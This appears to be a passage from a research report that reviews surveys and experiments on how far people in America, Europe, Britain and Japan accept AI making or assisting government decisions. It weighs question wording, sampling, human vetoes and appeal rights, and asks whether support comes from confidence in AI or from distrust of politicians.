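Many Americans apparently accept the state's use of AI in investigations but don't want AI to take part in governing. In the same list, 70 per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent in identifying suspects in a crime. Support was lower for selecting jurors, at 33 per cent.

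### How 41 per cent and 4 per cent can both be real

The 41 per cent who said they wanted AI to control most public policy should be compared with the 4 per cent who wanted it to have a big role in governing the country, not with the 27 per cent who accepted any role at all. Anyone who sincerely wants AI to control most public policy should also want it to have a big role in governing. Some of the gap between 41 and 4 per cent is due to differences in who was surveyed, and the rest is due to differences in the questions.

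Age explains only a little of the difference. People aged 18 to 39 make up somewhat more than a third of American adults. Even if everyone who told Kennedy and colleagues that AI should have a big role was in that age group, only about 11 per cent of the group would hold that view, 30 points below the Rasmussen figure. Young Americans are also not consistently more positive about AI. In the Pew survey, 61 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

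The Rasmussen sample was also limited to likely voters, some of whom may not have read the questions carefully. People who rush through a survey and agree with every proposal inflate support especially for unusual ideas, because few others support them. Support fell little as the proposals became more extreme, which is one reason to suspect this happened here. Putting one AI in charge of every major army is a far bigger step than letting it write domestic policy, but support for it was only six points lower. About a third of young voters may also really be willing to try even the extreme proposals. The published totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

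The introduction to the Rasmussen question probably raised support as well. It described many Americans as unhappy with their government and gave no reason to be wary of AI. Kennedy and colleagues included no complaint about politicians, and they listed governing alongside tasks such as weather forecasting and developing medicines. Governing may have looked like a poor use for AI by comparison.

Respondents to the two polls were also judging different AI systems. Rasmussen's phrase "if AI continues to improve" encourages people to imagine a future system without today's faults, and some may have imagined a nearly perfect one. The Pew question has no such condition, so people probably pictured the chatbots they knew in June 2025. A voter could truthfully give both answers if they want no AI in government now but would welcome a much better one in 20 years. The Rasmussen wording is relevant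 to research on benevolent AI despite its slant, because advocates of AI rule are also talking about future systems.

The response options also matter. Someone who would like AI to help draft budgets could choose a small role for it in Kennedy and colleagues' survey, as 23 per cent of respondents did. In the Rasmussen poll, the same person had to support or oppose giving AI control of most public policy, and "somewhat support" may have seemed the nearest fit. IE University's 2021 American result is consistent with this. Its question also offered only degrees of support and opposition, and 40 per cent of adults of all ages were in support, although the question included neither a complaint about officials nor the condition about progress. The sample was very small and the question had the flaw that König identified, but the result suggests that a figure near 40 per cent doesn't depend on interviewing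 young people.

No one has randomly varied these differences within a single survey, so it is impossible to say how much of the 37-point gap each one explains. The 4 per cent figure is a far better estimate of how many American adults now want AI to do much of the governing, because it comes from a larger probability sample and a more neutral question. The 41 per cent figure is better evidence of how many young voters will go along with the idea when a pollster links it to their frustration with politicians and promises that a machine would do better. A political campaign would do both, though it would also face opponents.

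### Who makes the final decision

The polls on governing don't specify whether people could overrule the AI. Mentioning human supervision changes the answers a lot.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 American adults, using an opt-in sample weighted to match the population. The survey asked about using AI to decide on parole, hiring, lending, college admission and who gets a medical procedure first. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and between 45 and 54 per cent did not want AI used at all. More people accepted AI as an assistant than as the final decision-maker, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

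In the same survey, 46 per cent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Even if this group included every supporter of unsupervised AI, more than three quarters of it must have been unwilling to let AI have the last word on a given decision.

Europeans show a similar pattern, though they are more open to AI in administration. In 2024, IE University asked whether people were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision, either fully automatically or with some human supervision. For setting welfare benefits, 12 per cent accepted full automation, 46 per cent wanted supervision and 41 per cent opposed any use of AI. For parole, the figures were 8, 28 and 64 per cent. Even for managing city traffic, which has little effect on people's rights, only 23 per cent accepted full automation. 86.5 per cent thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI in any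 of these ways.

The share of Europeans who would let AI determine welfare benefits is 59 per cent if the count includes AI supervised by an official, and 12 per cent if it includes only full automation. The 12 per cent figure is more relevant to paternalism, because a supervising official could side with the claimant. But even full automation wouldn't give AI the final say, since a claimant might still be able to appeal to a court and voters could still abolish the system.

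The voting app would act as the user's agent, following their political opinions rather than correcting their judgement, so the question about it also has less to do with paternalism than it might seem. Even so, only about a fifth of Europeans would trust it with their vote. The share was 35 per cent among those aged 18 to 24 and 9 per cent among those over 65.

Americans supported human control just as clearly in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Sixty-four per cent said AI development was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. People under 30 were more concerned than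 people over 60, which is another reason not to read the Rasmussen result as a sign that young Americans in general want to be governed by AI.

"Human control" is a broad phrase, however. One person may take it to mean that humans approve every important decision, and another that humans can switch the system off. The second reading would allow a great deal of delegation. Human control is also hard to reject as a goal, and respondents could call it important without giving anything up. About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. The result would be more informative if respondents had had to choose between human control and something else they value, such as lower taxes or better hospitals.

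### Faith, love and the wish for more control

Paternalism concerns a person's own life, so answers about private matters may be more informative than answers about government. Kennedy and colleagues found the strongest resistance to AI in two private matters. 73 per cent of people said AI should play no role in advising people on their faith in God, and 66 per cent said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Governing the country came third among the ten areas, at 60 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for weather forecasting.

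Nearly three quarters of Americans objected to AI giving advice about faith, even though people are free to ignore advice, so their concern was presumably not coercion. Some may think the subject is beyond a machine's abilities, and others that a person should settle such questions alone or with other people. Both groups would have at least as much reason to object if the AI could also enforce its opinion.

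People are more evenly divided on mental health. 11 per cent favoured a big role for AI in giving people mental health support, 34 per cent a small one and 36 per cent none. This is a personal matter, and many people who need help can't easily get it, so the alternative to an AI may be nobody. The question was about support, though, not about giving an AI powers such as keeping someone from leaving a hospital.

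Americans also want more say over the AI already in their lives. In the same survey, 57 per cent said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Some 61 per cent wanted more control over how it is used, while 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Some 73 per cent would let AI help with everyday tasks at least a little, but only 13 per cent would let it help a lot. People who want more control may want to use AI more, less or differently, but an AI that could overrule them would give them less control.

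Many people already accept another human's authority at work. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked people to choose between an imperfect human boss and a flawless AI one, and 90 per cent chose the human. The survey covered more than 3,000 adults in ten countries in October 2025, according to IE University's *Europe Tilts East*. This is one of the few poll questions that assume the AI is competent, but it doesn't establish that the AI is benevolent, since a flawless boss might still serve the company at the expense of its staff. Respondents preferred the human even though an employee can resign from a job in a way that a citizen can't resign from a state.

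### AI on the ballot and in the cabinet

Very few voters have had a chance to act on such opinions. König mentions an AI that ran for mayor in a Tokyo district, which refers to the 2018 election in Tama, a city in western Tokyo. The candidate, Michihito Matsuda, promised to let AI shape the city's policies. He came last of three with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9 per cent.

That result is much closer to the 4 per cent who want AI to have a big role in governing America than to any of the figures above 40. But it is weak evidence about attitudes to AI. The sitting mayor won easily, and an unknown human candidate with an ordinary programme might have done no better. Some of Matsuda's voters may only have wanted to protest. Those who were serious about AI were still voting for a human mayor, whom they could remove at the next election.

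In September 2025, without a popular vote, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister, with the task of keeping corruption out of public contracts. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional, but their reaction is poor evidence of what Albanians thought, because they had other reasons to oppose anything Rama did. The role was also far from paternalistic, since Diella was supposed to stop officials and companies from cheating the public and had no power over how Albanians run their own lives.

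## How much authority do people give AI in government when its role is spelled out?

Most polls about AI in government don't specify what the AI would do or whether anyone could stop it. Several vignette and conjoint experiments do, each for a single public decision, such as a budget or a visa. People generally accept AI that drafts a decision for politicians, but object when AI makes the decision itself. In one experiment with real money, though, most people chose to let an algorithm decide.

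### An EU budget from politicians, from AI or from both

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early experiment of this kind in April 2019, with 572 members of a German panel of unpaid volunteers. All read about 250 words on how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the spending. Only the last paragraph differed. One group read that EU politicians decide alone, another that an AI decides alone, and a third that an AI proposes a budget, which politicians then pass.

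Participants answered four sets of questions on scales from 1 to 5. The first set was about whether people like them had a say (input legitimacy). The second was about whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput legitimacy). The third was about whether the process would achieve EU goals such as better transport links, and the fourth was about whether participants accepted the decision (both output legitimacy). The table shows how far each arrangement with AI scored above or below politicians deciding alone.

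| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
| Accepting the decision | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

Starke and Lünich had expected people to think AI would be better than politicians at achieving the goals, but participants thought it would be worse, even though the pie chart was the same in every version. Good results may therefore not be enough to make AI government acceptable, because people may not recognise them as good once they know AI produced them. However, the text gave participants little reason for confidence, because it mentioned that the AI used all available data to deliver optimal results but didn't explain what counted as optimal.

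AI alone got lower ratings, but it still averaged 3.15 for achieving the goals, slightly above the middle of the scale. Ratings for having a say averaged only 1.90 even when politicians decided alone, so most participants felt they had little influence over the EU budget to begin with.

Participants also rated how automated each process was, mainly as a check that they had read the text. The average was 2.1 for politicians alone, 4.2 for the mixed arrangement and 4.5 for AI alone. People saw the mixed arrangement as almost as automated as AI alone, yet considered it about as fair as the human one. They apparently didn't mind AI doing most of the work as long as politicians approved the result.

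The same check suggests that the experiment understates resistance to AI deciding alone. Participants who had read that AI decides alone rated how large a role politicians played at 2.6 out of 5 on average. Some of them must have assumed that politicians were still involved, and participants might have rated AI deciding alone lower if the text had ruled this out.

### Wind farms and a citizens' council

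*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) later tested the mixed arrangement on choosing sites for wind turbines, which often leads to lawsuits in Germany. The researchers surveyed 1,205 people in July and August 2022, using an online panel with quotas for age, gender and education. Half read that an AI proposes sites based on technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance of wind power. The other half read that a council of citizens selects the sites. In both versions, the regional authority had to approve the choice.

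People felt they had slightly less of a say when AI made the proposals than when the council did, with averages of about 2.8 and 3.0 out of 5 (Cohen's d of roughly 0.24, a small effect). Ratings of fairness, achieving the goals and accepting the decision did not detectably differ.

The small gap may not be due to AI. The experiment compared AI with a citizens' council, an unusually participatory procedure that German planners don't routinely use. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller in a comparison with ordinary planning. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the authority's approval contributed to the good ratings.

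To test whether people accept more help from AI in an emergency, the researchers also had half of each group read a statement by Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, that energy can be used as a weapon. The statement made no detectable difference, but Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, so many people who didn't read it were probably already thinking about energy as a security issue.

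People's views on wind power had a far larger effect on whether they accepted the decision (a standardised effect of 0.63) than whether AI or the council proposed the sites (0.02). People who like wind turbines will accept a decision to build them from almost any source. A paternalistic AI couldn't count on this kind of support, because it would be overriding people who disagreed with it.

Lünich and colleagues contrast their result with a representative survey in which only about 15 per cent of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people are sceptical of the general idea but more pragmatic about a specific, pressing problem. Alternatively, people may think of AI replacing politicians when asked a general question, whereas participants in the experiment were told that an authority would have to approve the sites.

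### AI as one voice among several

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in Britain on how much weight people think AI should have in public decisions, alongside politicians, experts and ordinary citizens. People wanted AI to have considerably less weight than any of the three human groups. They also preferred AI that advises these groups to AI that decides by itself.

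People thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to giving citizens a voice or making the process fair, but they believed that experts contributed more to legitimacy overall. Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people considered AI less suitable for decisions with a strong ideological element. Similarly, in König's German survey, people who valued participation in democracy were especially sceptical of AI at higher levels of authority.

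These results count against letting AI correct people's goals as well as their means of reaching them. If people see AI as a kind of expert, they may welcome its estimate of how many lives a sugar tax would save but still want someone else to decide whether to impose the tax.

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and about AI or robots making decisions instead of them. Support was higher for help than for replacement in both countries. Opposition to replacement was especially strong in Britain, at 80 per cent, according to the press release *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, published by Pressat.

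People probably care less about who decides than the gap between the two answers suggests. The question about help included a promise of better decisions, which few people would oppose, and the question about replacement did not. The replacement question also mentioned robots, and people react more negatively to the same technology when it is called a robot.

Even so, people's answers to the two questions were only moderately correlated (0.5), so opinions about AI in parliament probably reflect more than opinions about AI in general. Pickering and colleagues argue that replacing representatives with AI raises a further concern, because parliaments depend on voters being able to see who represents them and hold those people responsible.

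### Visas and parking permits

Most contact between citizens and the state involves much smaller decisions than a budget. In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in Britain (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). Participants saw pairs of systems for processing work visas, then pairs for residents' parking permits, and chose the system in each pair that they would prefer the government to use.

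The systems varied at random in how much of the decision the algorithm made (from 25 to 100 per cent), and in accuracy, cost, whether applicants could appeal, and whether the public could find out how the algorithm worked. For parking permits, half the participants read about a council that issued them by location and had little discretion, and the other half about one that issued them according to need and had a lot. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

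| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, by location | Parking, by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Details of the algorithm are not available | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Human involvement made little difference, and its effect is clearly more than chance only for visas. In that case, accuracy mattered over four times as much as human involvement, and the right to appeal more than twice as much. On average, people would therefore prefer a visa algorithm that is right 99 per cent of the time and makes the whole decision to one that is right 80 per cent of the time and leaves three quarters of the decision to officials.

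The percentages may have been too abstract for this result to seriously challenge the idea that people insist on human control. It is hard to imagine an official making 75 per cent of a decision about one visa. If participants had taken the numbers literally, the algorithm's accuracy should have mattered much less when the algorithm made only a quarter of the decision, but Horvath and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Many participants probably looked for the most accurate and cheapest system without thinking much about how the features worked together, which would make human involvement seem less important to them than it is.

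Every system also included an official. Even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision, the description began with an administrator who "processes the application". The experiment varied how much officials contributed, but didn't specify who could overrule whom.

For permits based on need, the most popular systems gave officials only 25 per cent of the decision, though their lead could be due to chance. If the lead is real, it may be because people worry that officials with a lot of discretion will play favourites. Among people who would rather deal with an official than use an app, support for a visa system rose from 47 per cent when officials had no share of the decision to 54 per cent when they had 75 per cent, but officials' share made little difference to people who preferred apps.

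### When people choose the algorithm

Participants in these experiments judged systems for other people or for society as a whole. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024, *Public Choice*) instead asked participants to say who should make a decision about their own money. The 212 participants came from a University of Hamburg pool, and 98 per cent of them were students.

Participants earned tokens in three ways: through a coin toss, by counting zeros in a grid, and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. These stood for luck, effort and talent, which theories of fairness treat differently. The researchers then put participants into pairs, showed them what each had earned, and asked whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. Participants did this six times with different partners,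 and one round determined their pay.

The human decision-maker was an anonymous participant who had nothing to gain from the result and whose only instruction was to make a fair decision. The algorithm used a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany about what would be fair in the same situations. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other had earned none, 76 per cent of those surveyed would have left the tokens as they were and 22 per cent would have split them equally. The algorithm chose each option with a probability equal to the share of people who favoured it.

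Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to prefer it only if they had reason to fear a biased human. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings the human decision-maker preferred, since people often favour those who share even a trivial preference with them. The share choosing the algorithm hardly changed, so the algorithm's impartiality doesn't seem to explain the result. But a shared taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect bias, and people might react differently to a decision-maker from a rival party or ethnic group.

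After seeing the decisions, participants rated the human ones slightly higher for both fairness and satisfaction, by about a quarter of a point on seven-point scales. The researchers adjusted these results for how many tokens each participant won or lost. Participants were no more satisfied when they got the type of decision-maker they had chosen.

Inconsistency mattered much more. The algorithm dealt with each task separately, so it might reward one person's effort and then ignore the other's talent. Thirteen per cent of its decisions followed no recognisable principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones. Such decisions lowered fairness ratings by about 1.4 points, whether the algorithm or a human made them. Participants were much more tolerant of decisions that followed a principle different from their own. An AI government might therefore gain some acceptance from people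 who disagree with its values if it applied those values consistently.

The researchers ran sessions with another 134 participants who had no choice of decision-maker. Half got the algorithm and half got a human. Having no choice made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were. This is rare evidence on AI decisions that people didn't ask for, but the experiment lasted only 45 minutes and paid an average of €8.72. People might object more when a decision affects something larger, such as their pension.

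The experiment differs from government in other ways too. The decision-maker could only leave the tokens from a task where they were, split them or give them all to one person, whereas a finance minister has to weigh hospitals against roads with no common unit for comparing them. Participants also knew that the algorithm's idea of fairness came from the pooled opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger's opinion, so a preference for the algorithm may partly have been a preference for something like a vote. Chugunova and Luhan point out that people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. This counts against the idea that participants simply feared an eccentric stranger, but they may still have valued the larger group's opinion.

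Above all, the human alternative was weak. The stranger had no expertise, hadn't been elected and would never have to explain the decision. Participants also couldn't make the decision themselves. The result shows that many people will accept a binding decision from an algorithm when the alternative is a binding decision from somebody they have no reason to trust, but not that they would prefer the algorithm to a government they can vote out.

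*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) also let people choose their decision-maker, and found that a broader group preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of situations, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy. About 4,000 people took part, according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. Each imagined one of four decisions: who wins a coffee shop gift card, who gets a bank loan, who joins a clinical trial, or whether they must pay a large traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm, described how the two performed, and let them switch. Only the fine involved state power, and even there the court would be enforcing a law that people had made.

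Comparing humans with AI can also change what people think of humans. University of Exeter researchers asked people how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring, and varied which question came first. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* explains that people may start to question human decisions once they can imagine AI making them instead.

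### Is a human veto enough?

The budget experiment gives the best estimate of a human veto's effect because it compared AI that proposes budgets with AI that decides them. Letting AI decide alone lowered ratings of fairness, acceptance and having a say. Requiring politicians' approval reversed about four fifths of the drop in fairness and all of the drop in acceptance. But it reversed only about half of the drop in having a say, and a politician's power to reject an AI's budget doesn't give citizens any more influence over it.

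When politicians have to approve an AI's proposals, they can stop a bad one, but they also have to defend the decision in public and can lose an election over it. Participants may have cared about the veto, about having someone to blame, or about following the normal democratic procedure, and none of these experiments separates the three.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked participants in Britain to read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Compared with descriptions of human officials, descriptions of AI that made the service more efficient increased trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Other descriptions pointed out three problems with delegating to AI: officials can't properly assess its decisions, the state comes to depend on it, and citizens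 have no good way to challenge it. These descriptions sharply reduced both trust and the sense of control.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which an AI that works well gets more tasks until the state no longer has the expertise to take them back or make good use of a formal veto. Early approval of an efficient AI is therefore poor evidence that people would accept the dependence that might follow.

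Unlike a veto, the right to appeal belongs to the person affected and applies after the decision. In the visa and parking experiment, the right to appeal mattered much more than how much of the work officials did. This suggests people may tolerate a largely automated decision about themselves if they can challenge it, at least when the decision is routine. The experiment didn't specify whether a human would hear the appeal, so it isn't clear whether people wanted a human to make the final decision or just wanted a second chance.

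The token experiment shows that people don't always need a veto over an algorithm's decisions. Most participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision, even though they couldn't reject it either way. People seem to object to AI in government partly because it would replace elected politicians, over whom they have at least some power. They object less when they have no such power to lose.

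An experiment could test this by describing the same AI budget to everyone and independently varying three things: whether parliament can reject it, whether citizens can challenge it, and whether a later government can abolish the system. If parliament's veto explains the difference, only the first should matter much. Benevolent AI paternalism would remove all three protections. The participants who read that AI alone set the EU budget had no reason to think the arrangement was permanent, so they probably rated it more favourably than they would rate an AI with permanent power.

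## Does support for AI rule come from confidence in AI or distrust of politicians?

People who would rather have an AI than politicians run the country may have confidence in AI or may just distrust politicians. In a 2019 IE University survey, a quarter of Europeans said they would let an AI make important national decisions. Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians?* quotes Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the survey, as linking the result to "the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". His explanation was a guess, since the published figures don't compare people who trust politicians with people who don't.

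The two explanations are hard to separate because people who support AI rule are comparing AI with politicians. Suppose a voter rates politicians 3 out of 10 and AI 5, and so prefers AI. If an unusually honest government raises the voter's rating of politicians to 6, the voter will prefer politicians again without thinking any less of AI.

If support comes mainly from distrust, it should be highest among people who trust politicians least and fall when politicians improve. Almost any other replacement for politicians, such as a panel of judges, should also be about as popular as AI. If support comes mainly from confidence, it should be highest among people who like AI and feel they understand it, and it should grow as AI gets better, even under a good government. The difference matters for benevolent AI paternalism because its authority would be hard to revoke, so people who only wanted to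 be rid of the present politicians would still be governed by AI long after those politicians had gone.

### What Germans want from democracy

König designed a survey to find out who supports AI in politics, and collected the answers before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 1,115 participants, aged 18 to 74, came from an online panel representative of the German population. They read a short description of AI and its uses outside politics, then rated six political uses from 1 to 5, bearing in mind that AI would probably become more advanced. The six uses formed three pairs:

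- in administration, performing routine tasks and performing complex ones;
- in assisting politicians, helping to prepare political decisions and helping members of parliament to decide;
- in replacing politicians, taking decisions for them and standing in elections.

Only routine administration had an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale. Ratings fell as the AI's authority rose, and they were very low for replacing politicians. About 10 per cent of participants rated replacement 3 or higher, but this includes people who were neutral.

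König also measured how much participants agreed with five ideas of what democracy should be, and compared people who were otherwise similar in attitudes to AI, political trust, ideology, age and education.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for replacing politicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Many competing views, and a constant chance to challenge decisions | Lower (the strongest link) |
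| Populist | Politics that carries out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who work out the best policy | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with governing and don't need firm convictions | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics that gives people whatever they currently want, with all views equally valid | Higher |

None of these ideas made a clear difference to support for AI in administration or as an assistant to politicians, but optimism about AI in general did. König's full set of predictors explained 41 per cent of the variation in support for AI in administration, 35 per cent for assisting politicians and only 16 per cent for replacing them. Optimism had less than half as large an effect on support for replacing politicians as on support for either of the other uses.

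Confidence in AI therefore seems to increase people's acceptance of it as a helper much more than as a ruler. Part of this difference may be statistical, because little variation is left to explain when most people give the lowest rating. But that can't fully explain it, since people's ideas of democracy mattered only when AI would replace politicians.

Distrust of politicians explained support for AI rule less well than confidence in AI did. König measured trust in five institutions, satisfaction with how democracy works, and a feeling that politicians don't represent people like oneself. When the analysis included all three, only satisfaction made a detectable difference, with less satisfied people slightly more willing to replace politicians. Trust in institutions had a similar effect when König analysed it without the other two. König concludes that support for AI is not an expression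 of discontent, but discontent may contribute a little, since both links run in the direction that the distrust explanation predicts.

Populists' opposition to AI rule shows that people who believe in a single popular will don't want a machine to replace it with calculations. Populists are also known for their hostility to political elites, but König deliberately left that hostility out of the populism questions and asked only about carrying out the people's will. The result is therefore not evidence that people who despise politicians also oppose AI rule.

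The result for technocrats surprised König, since many theorists regard government by AI as the purest form of technocracy. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. There may still be a weak link, because people who scored higher on one of the three technocracy questions were slightly more supportive of replacing politicians. Technocrats were also keener on AI as an assistant, but not after König controlled for their general view of AI, so they may simply like AI more than other people do.

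The two groups that were more open to AI rule might not support a paternalistic AI. Majoritarian relativists want a government that gives people what they ask for, which a paternalistic AI would sometimes refuse to do. Post-democrats are happy to leave politics to somebody else, but they could still object when the government interferes with their diet or savings.

### Trust in government in Britain and Japan

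Pickering and colleagues studied the same question in November 2024, when many more people had used AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI or robots taking decisions for politicians was 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan. The table shows their estimates of how much support changes when someone moves from the lowest to the highest answer on a seven-point question and all other measured factors stay the same.

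| Question | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 |
| AI has many benefits | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| I know how AI can help me | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| AI scares me | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Trust in government made no detectable difference in Britain, and in Japan people who trusted the government were slightly more willing to let AI make decisions in its place. If people turned to AI because they distrusted their government, the first row would show clearly negative numbers. All three attitudes to AI mattered in both countries. This supports the confidence explanation, but less strongly than the table suggests, because people who see benefits in AI are likely to rate any particular use of it more highly, and everything Pickering and colleagues measured explained only about an eighth of the variation in support for replacement.

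The effect of trust may also look weak because two opposing effects cancel out. Distrust gives people a reason to want politicians replaced, but also a reason to fear the AI that would replace them. A government would have to buy the AI, install it and set its goals, so voters who think ministers are corrupt may expect the AI to be corrupt too.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) clearly shows the second effect in the organisation's member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. In a 2025 survey, people rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations, including lower costs, fair treatment and human control over critical decisions. On average, 35 per cent were confident about none of them, and 22 per cent about five or six. People who trusted their national government were more optimistic, and the best predictor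 of optimism was believing that the government would regulate new technologies properly. Trust in government naturally matters more in a survey about governments using AI than it would for an AI that replaced the government. Still, any real proposal for AI rule would start with an existing government, and the people most disgusted with that government would have the least reason to trust the handover.

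### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

The most quoted evidence for the distrust explanation comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI development. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of its 2025 surveys, reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

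The 58 per cent figure is probably the share of people who trust their chatbot, not the share who trust it more than elected officials. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) gives details of one round with 1,052 participants. In answer to separate questions, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials. These totals prove only that at least 30 per cent of participants (58 − 28) trusted a chatbot and did not trust officials. The share who trust chatbots more could be higher, because someone can distrust both and distrust officials more, but the totals don't show that it is 58 per cent.

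In the same round, many people who did not trust elected officials did not favour AI either. Only 28 per cent of participants trusted officials, and 72 per cent did not, though some of these were presumably neutral. Only 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. Even if all of them were among the 72 per cent, almost half of those who did not trust officials did not agree. Trust in chatbots isn't enough either, since at least 20 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot but did not agree that it could make better decisions.

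None of these questions gave the chatbot any power, so the answers concern its motives and competence, not whether people would let it decide.

The samples are another limitation. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and discuss the questions in online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Each round has about 1,000 participants from some 70 countries, or around 15 per country, which is too few to show much about any one country. The sample also excludes people who are not online, although Prolific describes it as globally representative.

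People on Prolific seem to be unusually familiar with AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* describes a 2024 survey that put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from panels matched more closely to the census. The Prolific participants saw AI as less of a threat, and 64 per cent of them had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI did not explain most of the gaps in attitudes, so weighting by those characteristics would probably not remove them. The survey covered only Americans and did not ask about AI in government, but it suggests that the true global figure for trust in chatbots is below 58 per cent.

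People trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Over the year, about 55 per cent trusted chatbots and 34 per cent trusted AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports the same gap in three rounds of about 1,000 people each. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, so trust in a chatbot is fragile without trust in the company. Support for AI rule that rests on confidence in AI could collapse when people are reminded who would own it.

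### Rule by experts

People have long told pollsters that someone other than politicians should govern. *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, argued that many Americans dislike political conflict, suspect politicians of serving themselves, and would happily leave decisions to people with nothing to gain from them. About three in ten agreed that government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions. The "stealth" in the title means that people want democracy to stay out of sight until they need it. They would still want to be able to step in, which a paternalistic AI would not allow, even if it might seem ideal for the job because it has no career to advance.

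Europeans were at least as open to experts making decisions. Bertsou and Pastorella (2017), whose results König summarises, analysed 2008 data from the 27 countries then in the European Union. The share of people with a positive view of experts making decisions ranged from 20 to 90 per cent across countries and was above half in 19 of them. When researchers counted only people with a consistently technocratic outlook, the shares were much lower, ranging from 6.5 per cent in Germany to 19 per cent in Greece across nine countries.

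More recently, in 2023, the Pew Research Center surveyed 30,861 people in 24 countries. In the median country, 58 per cent favoured a system run by experts instead of elected officials, the Daily Journal reported. Pew's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) notes that support for rule by experts had grown in many countries since 2017. That year, support fell short of an overall majority across 38 countries, according to Bershidsky, writing for Bloomberg.

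Few of these people seem to want elections abolished. In the same 2023 survey, the Pew Research Center found median support of 77 per cent for representative democracy. In a country with these two figures, at least 35 per cent of people would have approved of both systems, even though one replaces elected officials with experts. People can evidently call a system good without wanting it to replace the one they have, and the same is likely true in polls about AI.

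Support for rule by experts gives a baseline for judging support for rule by AI. If 50 per cent of a country would hand power to experts and 50 per cent would hand it to an AI, the support for AI may reflect only a wish for someone other than politicians. None of the overall European or American figures for AI rule reaches the 58 per cent baseline, including IE University's 51 per cent and the 41 per cent of young American voters in the Rasmussen poll. By this test, those polls give no evidence of support for AI as such.

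The test is rough because the surveys used different questions in different countries. It may also be too strict, because it assumes that most people who would accept rule by AI would also accept rule by experts, and König found no clear link between the two views. Suppose 50 per cent of a country supports rule by experts, 20 per cent supports rule by AI, and the two opinions are unrelated. Half of the AI's supporters, or 10 per cent of the country, would then want AI but not experts, and comparing the totals would miss this real support for AI.

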